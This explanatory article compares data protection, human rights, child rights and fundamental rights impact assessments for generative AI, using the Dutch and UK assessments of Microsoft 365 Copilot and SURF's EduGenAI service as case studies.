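# What data protection, human rights and child rights impact assessments catch and miss in generative AI

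## What the three kinds of assessment ask

An impact assessment is a written study of how a planned product, project or policy could affect people, done while the planners can still change it. Since 2023 companies and public bodies have applied three kinds of impact assessment to generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots, office assistants and image generators that produce text, pictures or sound on request. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) covers the handling of personal data. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) assesses a product, company or policy against all internationally recognised human rights. A child rights impact assessment (CRIA) does the same for the rights in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

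In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an organisation must carry out a DPIA before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, and a regulator can fine it for failing to. Human rights and child rights impact assessments rest mostly on UN standards that companies follow by choice. The EU's AI Act adds a fourth kind, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), for some organisations that use high-risk AI.

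### The data protection impact assessment

For years, organisations carried out privacy impact assessments voluntarily, as good practice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the EU in May 2018, made them a legal duty, and the UK kept that duty in its own version of the law, the UK GDPR. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)* (2018) that an organisation that skips a required DPIA could be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

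The duty falls on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf, may help with the DPIA or even write it, but the controller stays responsible for the result. "Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with data, including sending a user's question to a language model and storing the answer.

Article 35(1) requires the controller to assess any processing that will probably put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and to do so before the processing begins. The controller can't know the risk before assessing it, so the ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA?* treats this requirement as a screening test, in which the controller looks for red flags and leaves measuring the risk to the DPIA itself. Article 35(3) names three types of processing that always require a DPIA: extensive automated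 profiling with significant effects on people, large-scale use of special category data (such as data on health, sexuality or religion) or of criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The ICO's list adds ten more. Its 2018 edition included both new technologies and online services aimed at children, so a chatbot built for teenagers raises more than one flag.

Article 35(7) then fixes four things that every DPIA must contain.

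The first is a systematic description of the processing and its purposes. The controller describes what data it collects, where the data goes, who can see it and how long it is kept. It also describes the context, which in the ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?* includes whether people would expect such a use, whether children are among them and whether the public is already worried about the technology. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, opened a consultation on a common form, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). The form starts with fields for the controllers, processors and sub-processors, then covers the data, the purposes, any secondary uses and the technical means.

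The controller next assesses necessity and proportionality by asking whether the plan achieves its purpose and whether there is another reasonable way to achieve it. The controller also states its legal basis for using the data and explains how it will keep the data to a minimum and prevent the system from gradually being put to new uses. For a chatbot, the controller should ask at this stage whether the chatbot needs to remember past conversations at all.

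The third element is an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and the fourth is the measures the controller plans to take to address them.

The third element covers more than data protection. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), on the chatbot My AI in the messaging app Snapchat, interprets "rights and freedoms" as people's general rights, with specific reference to the European Convention on Human Rights. The ICO's guidance lists discrimination, physical harm, financial loss and lost access to services among the harms to look for, and its *What is a DPIA?* adds that effects on society as a whole may be relevant. On paper, a DPIA therefore overlaps heavily with a human rights assessment. But the legal text limits a DPIA to harm that comes from the processing of personal data, and to risks to "data subjects", the people whose data it is. Someone who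 takes the wrong dose of a medicine because a neighbour passed on a chatbot's mistake falls outside both limits.

In a 2019 case against South Wales Police, which the ICO quotes, the High Court in London said that a controller preparing a DPIA must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". A DPIA fails if it starts from a demonstrably false basis or is clearly inadequate. The standard concerns the care taken in forecasting harm, so a careful DPIA can meet it and still be wrong about the harm.

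The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and should seek the views of the people concerned or record why it did not. It does not have to publish the DPIA, though the ICO calls publication good practice and accepts a redacted version or a summary. Most DPIAs therefore remain unpublished. The ICO says its guidance is under review because Parliament amended the UK rules in 2025. According to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), all the data protection provisions of that Act were in force by 19 June 2026.

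### The risk matrix, residual risk and prior consultation

The ICO suggests rating risks on a grid of likelihood against severity. On its sample forms, the likelihood of harm is remote, possible or probable, the severity is minimal, significant or severe, and the overall risk is low, medium or high. Warwickshire County Council's form has the same nine combinations. Completed assessments show the overall risk for four of these combinations. Two are in the ICO's *Step 5*, part of a sample DPIA for a children's game, and two are in the ratings that Snapchat's owner, Snap, gave to My AI, as recorded in the ICO's decision.

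| Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk | The harm in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Minimal | Low | Abuse drives children out of the game's online community (ICO sample) |
| Remote | Significant | Medium | Excessive profiling harms vulnerable teenagers (Snap) |
| Possible | Significant | Medium | Personalised offers push children into in-game purchases (ICO sample) |
| Probable | Significant | High | Teenagers see content or advertisements unsuitable for their age (Snap) |

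Under the guidance, a significant possibility of very serious harm may be enough for a high rating on the grid, and so may a high probability of minor harm to a great many people. The harm must, however, be "more than remote", a requirement that matters for rare but very large harms.

Rating a risk on the grid still takes judgement. The guidance attaches no percentages to "possible" or "probable", and it lets an organisation use another method. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) asked 26 practitioners how they work, and their methods varied. Of the 22 who described how they find risks, five started from the goals of privacy protection and the principles of the GDPR. One followed the ICO's list, and another combined the Dutch government's standard risks with those in the FRAIA, a Dutch questionnaire on algorithms and rights. Nine explained how they rate risks.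 One splits a security risk into unauthorised access, unauthorised changes and loss of data, rates each, and then merges the ratings into one. Another always scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Two competent assessors could easily give the same chatbot different ratings, and a reader who sees only the word "medium" cannot tell which method produced it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for planned safeguards. Snap rated the risk of unsuitable content for teenagers as high before its safeguards and medium after. Its rating for the profiling risk fell from medium to low.

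That second rating determines whether the organisation must consult the regulator before going ahead. Article 36(1) requires the controller to do so if the DPIA shows that the processing "would result in a high risk in the absence of measures" to reduce it. The ICO applies this only to residual risk, although the clause, read literally, could cover every risk that started out high. An organisation that has reduced a high risk to medium therefore need not consult the ICO, but one that accepts a remaining high risk must. The ICO said in its 2018 guidance that it would give written advice within eight weeks, or 14 in complex cases. It can also issue a formal warning or ban the processing.

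The weak point is that the organisation wanting to launch the product also sets the residual risk rating. Rating the risk medium instead of high removes the duty to show the plan to anybody. The ICO said in 2018 that it expected to see only a small percentage of all DPIAs.

### The human rights impact assessment

An HRIA starts from people and their rights, whether or not personal data is involved. Its usual basis is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They say companies have a responsibility to respect human rights and should examine how they affect those rights, a process called due diligence. The Principles are not a treaty, and they set no deadline comparable to the GDPR's requirement that an assessment be done "prior to the processing".

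BSR, a consultancy that has carried out many human rights assessments for technology companies, describes the method in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025). The assessors first set the scope, which can be a model, a product, a single use, a sale or a whole country, and secure the cooperation of the teams that will have to act on the findings. They then ask how the product could affect each right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two UN covenants (on civil and political rights, and on economic, social and cultural rights) and the core labour conventions. BSR makes a subtle distinction between a "human rights assessment" and a "human rights *impact* assessment". People in the field generally expect the latter to go deeper and to include direct talks with those affected.

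Severity has three parts under Principle 14. Scale is the gravity of the harm, scope is the number of people it affects, and remediability is whether they can be restored to their previous position or an equivalent one. Rating these separately shows differences that a one-word rating in a grid can hide. A chatbot that insults a user and a chatbot that reveals where a user is hiding from a violent partner may each affect one person, but an apology can partly repair the first harm and nothing can undo the second. Likelihood still matters when a company cannot address every harm at once. It should begin with the harms that are most severe and likely, or with those that delay would make irreversible.

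BSR also wants assessors to trace how harm to one right can lead to harm to another. If a chatbot leaks somebody's personal details, for example, strangers may use them to find and attack that person, which turns a privacy problem into a threat to life. Assessors should also consider how harm accumulates, because millions of stereotyped pictures from an image generator may feed discrimination or violence over several years, even though each one does little damage. They should look separately at people whom the law, social custom or poverty puts at a disadvantage, and at those who will not come forward to complain because they need to stay hidden.

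Unlike the risk matrix, the Guiding Principles set out what each company owes when harm occurs. A company causes a harm if its own actions are enough to bring it about. It contributes if it acts alongside others, or leads or enables somebody else to do the harm. It is directly linked to a harm if it did neither but the harm is tied to its products, services or operations through a business relationship, such as one with a customer or supplier. A company that causes harm should stop and help to put it right. One that contributes should end its own part, share in the remedy, and use whatever influence it has over the others. One that is only linked to the harm should use its influence but is not required to provide the remedy itself. Several companies usually stand between a generative AI model and its user, so what a company owes often depends on whether it contributed to a harm or is only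 linked to it, a distinction the Principles leave to judgement.

BSR acknowledges that the method is more qualitative than quantitative, does not replace technical testing, and can miss risks that do not involve people. The lack of published assessments is a larger problem for anyone who wants to judge the results. Under the Principles, companies should account for how they deal with their effects on human rights, but they do not have to release a full HRIA. In February 2025 BSR wrote that it and others had carried out many standalone assessments of AI for companies, and that none had been published in full.

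### The child rights impact assessment

People who work with the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child often group its rights under three headings: protection from harm, provision of things such as education and health care, and participation in decisions and in social life. The Convention binds states. It does not require companies to make or publish a child rights impact assessment (CRIA), so governments and companies mostly make them as a matter of policy.

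Three articles of the Convention shape a CRIA. Article 3 makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. This requires more than the absence of harm, because a product can be safe and still be worse for children than no product. Under Article 5, the guidance that adults give should change with the child's evolving capacities, as the child becomes more able to decide things alone. Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters that affect them, and obliges adults to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. Adults who assess a product for children without consulting any children therefore leave out something that the Convention treats as a right.

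In Britain, some of this has entered data protection law indirectly. The ICO's Children's code, a set of 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use, requires a DPIA that takes account of "differing ages, capacities and development needs", as quoted in the ICO's *Step 1*. The sample DPIA for a children's game also names the right at stake in each row, such as protection from economic exploitation or freedom of association. It lists parental controls as a risk when parents use them to monitor children without making that clear to the child. An assessor who thought only of protection would probably have listed parental controls as a safeguard. The 2025 Act has since added a duty about "children's higher protection matters" for such services. The ICO explained this duty in guidance of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner’s Office updated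 data protection by design and by default guidance* (2026).

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a FRIA from certain deployers of high-risk AI systems, chiefly public bodies and private firms that provide public services. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, as distinct from its developer. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system could affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. It may build on a DPIA that already covers some of this. It must also notify the authority that supervises the market of the results, which the GDPR does not require for an ordinary DPIA. The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2025 and 2026, so the starting date in the original 2024 text may no longer apply.

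Assessment methods are still in development. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) sets out elements of a model template, including a colour-coded matrix for severity, and reports positive feedback on its approach from expert meetings in Istanbul, Barcelona and Ankara between 2022 and 2024. Approval at a workshop is some evidence that people can use a method, but not that two teams using it would reach the same rating, which is harder to establish.

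### Who knows what along the chain

Most generative AI reaches its users through several organisations. A model developer trains the model. A product builder rents access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's, and adds instructions, filters and a user interface. A deployer then offers the product to its own staff, customers or pupils. One company can have more than one of these roles.

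My AI shows how the information needed for an assessment can be split between companies. Snap built the chatbot around a model from OpenAI and offered it to its own users. When a user typed a question, Snap sent it to OpenAI with earlier questions, whether the user was between 13 and 17, the user's city if the user had allowed that, and Snap's guidelines for the answer. Snap checked the model's reply against a list of terms before showing it. If the question suggested that the user wanted to buy something, some of the data also went to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement. The ICO concluded that Snap was the sole controller for Snapchat users' data in My AI, because Snap alone decided why and how to process it. Snap therefore had to make the DPIA, although it had not trained the model. It knew how many teenagers used the chatbot and what the filters blocked, but it would have had to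 rely on OpenAI for information about what went into the model's training or how the model behaved in tests before release.

The law partly addresses this problem. A controller's contracts should require its processors to help with the DPIA, and the ICO allows a controller to draw on a DPIA by the developer of a new technology. But the ICO says only that the developer's DPIA may "inform" the controller's own, because the developer cannot know who will use the product or for what.

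### One product, three assessments: a homework chatbot

Suppose a secondary school wants its pupils, aged 11 to 16, to use a chatbot that gives hints on homework. A small company sells the chatbot, which it built on a large developer's model. Pupils log in with school accounts, and teachers can read the conversations.

For the DPIA, the school is probably the controller and the small company its processor. If the company also uses the conversations for its own purposes to improve its product, it becomes a controller for that part. The assessors list what pupils are likely to type, which includes mentions of illness or trouble at home as well as algebra. They ask whether the chatbot needs names, how long the conversations are kept, and whether the model developer keeps a copy. If they rate the chance that a private disclosure reaches the wrong reader as possible and the harm as significant,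 the risk is medium under the approach in the ICO's sample. The school might then remove names before anything leaves its own systems, delete conversations after 30 days, and record the residual risk as low.

None of that shows whether the hints are any good. An HRIA would examine this, because education and freedom from discrimination are human rights. BSR notes that models often train on mainly Western data and perform unevenly across languages, so pupils who write in a second language may get worse help. The harm to each pupil is modest in scale, but its scope grows with every school that buys the product, and it becomes difficult to remedy once the exams are over. An HRIA also treats responsibility differently. If the small company leaves conversations on an unprotected server, it causes the harm. If the school makes the chatbot compulsory knowing that it doesn't work with a blind pupil's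 screen reader, the school and the company that built the product both contribute to that pupil's exclusion. A model developer that only rented out its model and did nothing to enable either harm is at most linked to them.

The CRIA team first asks whether pupils are better off with the chatbot than with a homework club or with nothing, which the other two assessments can easily miss. It then considers younger and older pupils separately. A teacher who reads an 11-year-old's conversations may be looking after the child, but doing the same with a 16-year-old may stop the pupil from asking anything that matters. The ICO would accept a DPIA that leaves out consultation for a good recorded reason, such as commercial confidentiality. A CRIA team has far less room to leave out pupils' opinions, and it should be able to say what changed because of them.

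If the school later lets the chatbot mark homework, the AI Act also becomes relevant, because its high-risk list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes. Once Article 27 applies, a state school in the EU would then have to carry out a FRIA, even if it originally bought the chatbot as a homework helper.

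## How public bodies assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that summarises, drafts and answers questions inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. Public bodies in the Netherlands, Britain and Denmark have written DPIAs for it, so their methods can be compared on a single product. The Dutch paid testers to record what the software did, then negotiated with Microsoft over the results. Britain's ICO relied largely on Microsoft's documents when it drafted a DPIA for its staff's use of Copilot.

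When a user types a prompt into Word or another program, Copilot searches the organisation's files, emails and meeting notes through Microsoft Graph, an interface that links Microsoft's services. It sends what it finds to a large language model along with the prompt. The model's reply goes through further processing before it appears on the screen. Copilot relies on the organisation's existing access permissions, so if a folder of sick notes has been open to all staff for years without anyone noticing, Copilot can now quote from it. *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), by the information security service for Dutch municipalities (IBD), calls such poorly restricted documents an important risk and adds that Graph also uses metadata about users' behaviour.

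Using Copilot creates two sets of personal data. Content data consists of the prompts, the replies and the documents that Copilot draws on. Diagnostic data records how people use the software. Many diagnostic records are part of what Microsoft calls "required service data", which it says it needs to deliver the service. According to Microsoft's *Required service data*, the diagnostic events in this category do not include content but may include pseudonymised identifiers (codes that stand in for a person's name), so Microsoft treats them as personal data. Three of the four high risks that the Dutch assessment found concerned these usage records, and the fourth concerned what Copilot writes.

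### What the Dutch testers did

Two Dutch organisations, SURF and SLM, published the DPIA in December 2024. SURF is the IT cooperative of the country's education and research institutions. SLM is an office in the Ministry of Justice and Security that negotiates with Microsoft, Google and Amazon for the central government. SURF's version was 213 pages long and listed four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable.

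SURF's compliance team did the research with Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy. They looked only at staff and adult students because Microsoft does not sell the paid education licence for minors, according to *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) from the VO Council, the association of Dutch secondary schools. School boards still received SURF's advice, although it included no findings about most of their pupils.

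The DPIA also does not replace those that individual institutions must do, since each is the controller for its own use of Copilot. In *Microsoft Update*, Microsoft's public sector lead, Jet de Ranitz, calls it an overarching assessment that helps government bodies and universities do their own. But a single university could hardly afford months of testing, and would have little chance of getting a company of Microsoft's size to change anything.

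PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* gives the fullest account of the testing, drawing on the 217-page update of September 2025. The testers used Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser, and intercepted the network traffic. Interception normally means placing a program between the tester's computer and the internet to read messages that the software would otherwise send out encrypted. The testers counted 208 types of telemetry event, which are short reports that software sends to its maker about what is happening in it. An assessor can use such a list to check whether the supplier's documentation accounts for everything the software sends, though the number alone is not evidence of harm.

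The assessors also used the right of access under Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. An assessor can make this request for a test account whose activity is already known. Some of the diagnostic data fields in Microsoft's reply were empty, and Microsoft later explained that it collects nothing for them. Intercepted traffic can support that explanation for data that leaves the user's computer, but outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's statement for records that its servers create.

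To assess the quality of the answers, the testers gave Copilot material they knew. In one test, they gave it access to ten articles in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents, and asked a question about international data transfers. Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but every reference led to the same one of the ten articles. The testers could tell at once that something was wrong because they knew what was in the folder, but an employee who asks the question to learn the answer doesn't have that knowledge.

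These methods cannot show how long Microsoft keeps a record on its servers or what its filters removed from a reply, because nobody outside the company can observe either. A few test prompts can prove that an error occurs, but not how often. They are also no substitute for a search for security flaws, several of which researchers later found in Copilot.

### The four high risks

The assessors rated these risks high in December 2024:

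1. People could not properly exercise their right of access, because Microsoft's answers about their diagnostic data were incomplete and hard to understand.
2. Organisations had too little insight into, and control over, the required service data that Microsoft processes.
3. Microsoft kept diagnostic data for an unclear or excessive time, during which somebody could link pseudonymised records back to a person.
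4. Copilot could generate inaccurate or incomplete personal data, and users could rely on it.

In its memo to the government's IT chiefs, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), SLM Rijk mainly blamed Microsoft's lack of transparency. SURF called the information it had received "incomplete and incomprehensible", as quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025).

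The fourth risk differs from the other three because better documentation cannot remove it. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a false statement about a named person is still personal data. SURF gave the example of a question about a professor or a politician, which Copilot might answer wrongly and the user might believe. Erasmus Magazine contrasted this with a blog post in which Microsoft admitted that Copilot would sometimes be "usefully wrong", though SURF doubted that such errors were useful. Errors about people can do more harm than a wrong date in a draft speech, which takes a few minutes to fix. For example, a wrong statement in a summary of a job applicant's file could lead an employer to reject the applicant.

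SURF advised institutions not to use Copilot for now. SLM told ministries that they could not yet use it lawfully, but allowed pilots already under way to continue if they stayed manageable. This meant, for example, that ministries could not roll Copilot out fully, use it in ways that the AI Act bans or classes as high-risk, or use it with the aim of processing personal data, and that they needed enough internal supervision. SLM also began a FRAIA, but stopped because the questionnaire was poorly suited to a general-purpose system.

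According to SLM, both Microsoft and government bodies had to take measures. It expected the organisational measures, which no agreement with Microsoft could replace, to take government bodies the most effort: training staff to notice wrong output, managing who has access to what, and putting their files in order.

### Microsoft's commitments

Microsoft answered the findings in a letter from Aleš Holeček, a chief technology officer. Its spokesman Loutfi Belghmidi published the letter in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. Microsoft (2025) later put online a further reply, whose file name suggests that the letter dates from 16 December 2024. Two days after that date, SLM wrote that Microsoft had not yet made any concrete commitments. The letter's wording explains how Microsoft could have answered the findings without making such commitments.

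Microsoft promised to introduce a policy by 4 April 2025 of keeping personal data in diagnostic records for at most 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal purposes. For service data, it promised a document with more detailed categories, purposes and typical retention times. For access requests, it promised to write a reading guide and "evaluate options" for a better format. It also made three commitments on accuracy, none of which required Copilot to make fewer mistakes: to discuss an approach to an industry standard, to investigate ways for customers to evaluate Copilot's output themselves, and to offer insights into its own practices.

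Microsoft also wrote in the letter that it understood that "your DPIA for M365 Copilot will be amended by SLM" to reflect that Microsoft had addressed the concerns. A buyer that bargains over a DPIA needs the supplier's cooperation to learn anything about the servers, but the supplier has a strong interest in the resulting rating.

In April 2025 de Ranitz reported that Microsoft had met its commitments ahead of the deadline and was confident that SLM and SURF could now reconsider the high ratings. On accuracy, she cited a new certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how companies organise their work on AI. The standard sets no limit on the share of false statements in a chatbot's answers, so the certificate is weak evidence on accuracy, the point that worried the Dutch. De Ranitz also argued that Microsoft and its customers share responsibility for inaccurate output, and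 that customers should teach their staff that Copilot predicts text and must not replace their own decisions.

### Why the ratings fell

SURF published new ratings in September 2025. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reported eleven risks, the same number as before, with two rated medium and nine low. The four risks previously rated high had dropped, two to medium and two to low. SURF withdrew its general advice against Copilot and recommended restraint, with a separate decision for each type of use.

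A lower rating could have several causes, and they are not equally good news for the people whose data is at stake.

| High risk in December 2024 | What had happened by September 2025 | Nature of the change | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access requests | Microsoft explained the empty fields and committed to better access to diagnostic information | Explanation and promise | Low |
| Opaque service data | Microsoft published more documentation | Explanation | Low |
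| Retention of diagnostic data | Microsoft set a limit of 18 months | Change in how Microsoft handles data | Medium |
| Inaccurate personal data | Microsoft promised changes to the user interface and added a new filter | Promise, with one change to the product | Medium |

The two risks that fell furthest did so mainly because Microsoft explained itself better. This is a real gain where secrecy was the problem, because people can only use their right of access effectively if they can understand the answers to their requests. But the explanations did not reduce the amount of data Microsoft collected, so anyone who thought 208 types of telemetry event were too many still has the same objection.

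Microsoft changed its own practice most clearly on data retention. It adopted the 18-month period promised in the letter, but the assessors considered this excessive and still rated the risk medium. Microsoft replied that it may need the data for the whole period, for three purposes it had agreed with the Dutch. According to PPC Land, customers can in theory shorten the period by deleting a user's account or leaving Microsoft 365. Neither option is much help to employees who want more privacy while keeping their jobs.

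On accuracy, Microsoft had promised to add "friction" to the user interface, meaning features that push users to check what they read. The details were confidential, and Microsoft had not yet introduced the features by September. The one visible change was the Workplace Harms filter. According to Microsoft's Michael Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, the filter helps stop the model from evaluating employees based on workplace communications, and Microsoft introduced it in dialogue with works councils, which represent employees. For example, Copilot should not answer a manager who asks which team member is the laziest.

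The filter may well be an improvement for the employee, but the assessors had two complaints about it. Microsoft had published only four sentences on its purpose, and customers could neither adjust it nor switch it off. A filter that removes too much can leave a misleading picture of a person, for example by suppressing the favourable half of an assessment. The assessors had identified a risk of inaccurate *and incomplete* personal data, so a badly tuned filter could reduce the inaccuracy but make the data less complete.

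Privacy Company stated that the low risks are low only if institutions take the recommended measures. They have to write policies on generative AI, use the privacy-friendly settings, block Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, and monitor the quality of work produced with it. A university that buys Copilot but skips these steps cannot rely on SURF's ratings. SURF also asked institutions for copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data or faulty filtering. These could in time provide some evidence of how often such errors occur, which test prompts cannot show. However, people complain only about errors they notice, and a student may never learn that a lecturer received inaccurate information about them from Copilot.

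The change from high to medium also meant that institutions did not need a prior consultation with the Dutch regulator. But the assessors planned a new evaluation after six months and warned that they might rate the two medium risks high again if Microsoft did too little.

### The reassessment of May 2026

SLM and SURF completed the next reassessment in May 2026, and the same two medium risks remained. Kimmijser, writing for Microsoft, presented the result as confirmation that the public sector could use Copilot responsibly, and said that the four high risks had been "mitigated or reduced". SURF's own announcement, linked in *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Rense Kuipers, 2026), describes the privacy risks as still orange despite improvements. Both descriptions fit the same ratings. The threatened return to high did not happen, but another eight months of talks had not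 reduced either risk to low.

By then the disagreement had narrowed to two questions. One is how long Microsoft needs to keep diagnostic data. Kimmijser answers that keeping it for 18 months is compatible with the GDPR's rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary, because Microsoft uses it to keep the service secure, up to date and working, and because it includes no customer data. Outsiders cannot judge this without knowing how Microsoft uses the data towards the end of the 18 months, which only Microsoft knows.

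Microsoft and the assessors disagreed about who is responsible when Copilot makes a false statement about a person. Microsoft's position is that Copilot supports users and makes no decisions for them, so users should review its output and organisations should make sure users understand what kind of tool it is. This position has some merit, because a false sentence that would do a lot of harm in an unchecked letter does none if a careful person corrects it in the draft. But the assessors argued that Copilot's conversational interface encourages people to mistake predicted text for fact. As controller, the university or ministry using Copilot is also legally responsible for the accuracy of personal data, but it cannot retrain the model, adjust the filter or redesign the interface. It can only train people, restrict uses or do without the product.

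The University of Twente chose restricted use, starting with a pilot for 250 employees, Kuipers reported in September 2026. The university's head of information security, Henk Swaters, knew of SURF's remaining concerns but did not think they justified keeping Copilot out, since a thorough data protection assessment existed. He also said that many employees were already using AI that the university did not provide. This is a fair point against an outright ban, and a DPIA of a single product easily misses it. A ban would make students' privacy worse if staff responded by pasting student files into a free chatbot on their phones.

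### Assessments based on the supplier's documents

In 2024 the ICO, which has to follow the DPIA rules as well as enforce them, drafted a DPIA for its own use of Copilot. The 169-page draft (ICO, 2024) is version 0.1, so it may differ from what the ICO finally approved. The appendices include Microsoft's contract terms, its description of Copilot's privacy and security, and its guide for public sector customers, *GDPR and Generative AI* (2024), which explains how Copilot works and uses personal data.

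The ICO limited the draft to the new effects of switching on Copilot and Graph, and referred to an earlier DPIA on Microsoft 365 as a whole for the contract terms. In a December 2022 assessment of the suite, the ICO (2022) noted that Microsoft acts as controller for some processing to support its own operations, and concluded that "we must accept that this processing takes place". It then repeated Microsoft's statements that the company generally aggregates personal data before using it and does not use customer data for advertising.

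Assessing only what is new saves describing the same email system every time it gains a function, but it leaves in place any problems that the earlier assessment missed. Three of the four high risks in the Dutch assessment lay in diagnostic and service data, which an earlier DPIA on the whole suite would largely cover. An assessor who examines only what Copilot adds may never look at that data again.

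NHS England publishes the *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* for hospitals and other care organisations to adapt. On the template's page, last edited in May 2026, it tells them to review each use, because the risk can vary with the purpose, and suggests that they may want separate DPIAs for specific uses. This is good advice, and it covers something the Dutch testers could not settle centrally. Using Copilot to summarise patients' letters carries a different risk from using it to summarise a meeting about parking, although the network traffic may look the same.

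The template covers the paid product that works with an organisation's own files. A separate NHS *Data Protection Impact Assessment* covers Copilot Chat, which draws on the public web. SLM made the same distinction in its memo because Microsoft sells several systems under the name Copilot. A buyer who finds a published "Copilot DPIA" therefore has to check which product it covers.

Microsoft also supplies a template for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which customers can adapt. *"Build Your Own" M365 Copilot DPIA templates*, by Microsoft employee Manny Sahota (2025), announced one version for the public sector and one for businesses in June 2025, after similar templates for Office 365 in April. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) broadly follows a sample form from the Irish regulator. When it appeared, the four high risk ratings from the Netherlands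 still applied.

Such a template is useful because Microsoft knows its product better than any customer does. A small council with no privacy specialist will probably write a better DPIA with the template than without it. But the supplier then provides both the product and the framework the customer uses to assess it, while the customer remains accountable for the result.

| Assessment | Main evidence | Risks |
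|---|---|---|
| SURF and SLM Rijk, December 2024 | Intercepted traffic, access requests, test prompts, exchanges with Microsoft | Four high (access, service data, retention, inaccurate personal data) and seven smaller |
| SURF update by Privacy Company, September 2025 | Technical tests, plus Microsoft's new explanations and promises | Two medium (inaccurate personal data, retention) and nine low |
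| ICO draft, 2024 | Microsoft's guides and contract terms, the ICO's earlier DPIA | Only the added effects of Copilot and Graph are in scope |
| NHS England template, 2026 | A central model text, which each organisation completes with local facts | Vary with the use; each organisation rates its own |
| Microsoft template, 2025 | A supplier's form, which each customer completes | The customer identifies and rates them |

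The comparison is limited because the documents come from different years and concern different licences, and the last two are forms that somebody still has to fill in. Some of the Dutch findings also didn't depend on testing. A careful reader of Microsoft's documentation could have noticed that it gave no clear retention period and did not explain the service data. But somebody had to send an access request to learn that the answer was incomprehensible. A buyer could also learn from Microsoft's documents that Copilot makes mistakes, but it took a test to find five paper titles with one source behind them.

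Besides testing Copilot, the Dutch bodies SURF and SLM each represented a large group of customers and were prepared to advise the whole group against buying it. The ICO's statement about having to accept Microsoft's processing may have been realistic for one organisation with one contract. The High Court's standard of reasonable enquiry does not settle whether reading the supplier's documents is enough. If the standard required every council that buys office software to intercept the software's traffic, hardly any could comply. That is a good reason to test a widely used product once, centrally, and publish the results.

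### EduGenAI and the limits of testing before launch

The Dutch testers assessed Copilot when Microsoft was already selling it, whereas SURF had a DPIA done for EduGenAI, its own generative AI service for education, before the launch.

Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* describes a service that gives users access to several models in one place. SURF hosts open-source models in its own data centre in Amsterdam. For commercial models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, EduGenAI sends pseudonymised requests to the cloud. It will also connect to one or more search engines to bring answers up to date.

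At this stage the assessors could map where the data would go. They could not yet test how accurate the answers would be or how the service would affect human rights more widely, because the service was unfinished and students and teachers were not yet using it for real work. The assessors found high risks here too, and set goals for the service's development to address them. The high risks can all be reduced, provided that SURF and its partner, the AI Hub, meet all the goals and educational institutions help to test whether the measures work.

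The two DPIAs have opposite weaknesses. The EduGenAI assessors came early enough to influence the design, and their client could act on a finding without negotiating with anybody, but they had nothing to test for accuracy. The Copilot assessors could test accuracy, but every change had to come from Microsoft. An early DPIA also can't remove the dependence on suppliers. SURF can decide what data it sends to a commercial model, and pseudonymisation is a real safeguard if users keep names out of their prompts, but SURF can't control how often the model invents a paper. It would be sensible to assess such a service twice, on paper before the launch and with tests soon after it.

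### When the product changes after approval

A DPIA describes a product as it was on a certain date. Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires the controller to review the assessment where necessary, at least when the risk changes. The supplier of cloud-based office software can change that risk overnight, and the customer may have to read an administrator's notice to find out.

A DPIA can become inaccurate when Microsoft changes how Copilot handles data. In April 2025, de Ranitz wrote that Microsoft's EU Data Boundary "guarantees the processing and storage of data in Europe", and a customer could have copied that sentence into its DPIA in good faith. Microsoft later introduced flex routing, a setting that allows Copilot to send requests to models outside the EU at busy times. When the setting is on, the older DPIA is wrong about where data goes, though users may see no change on screen. TechRadar's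 *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into question* explains where administrators can turn flex routing off, and advises those who keep it that they may need a DPIA for processing in those countries. They may also have to update what they tell staff and customers.

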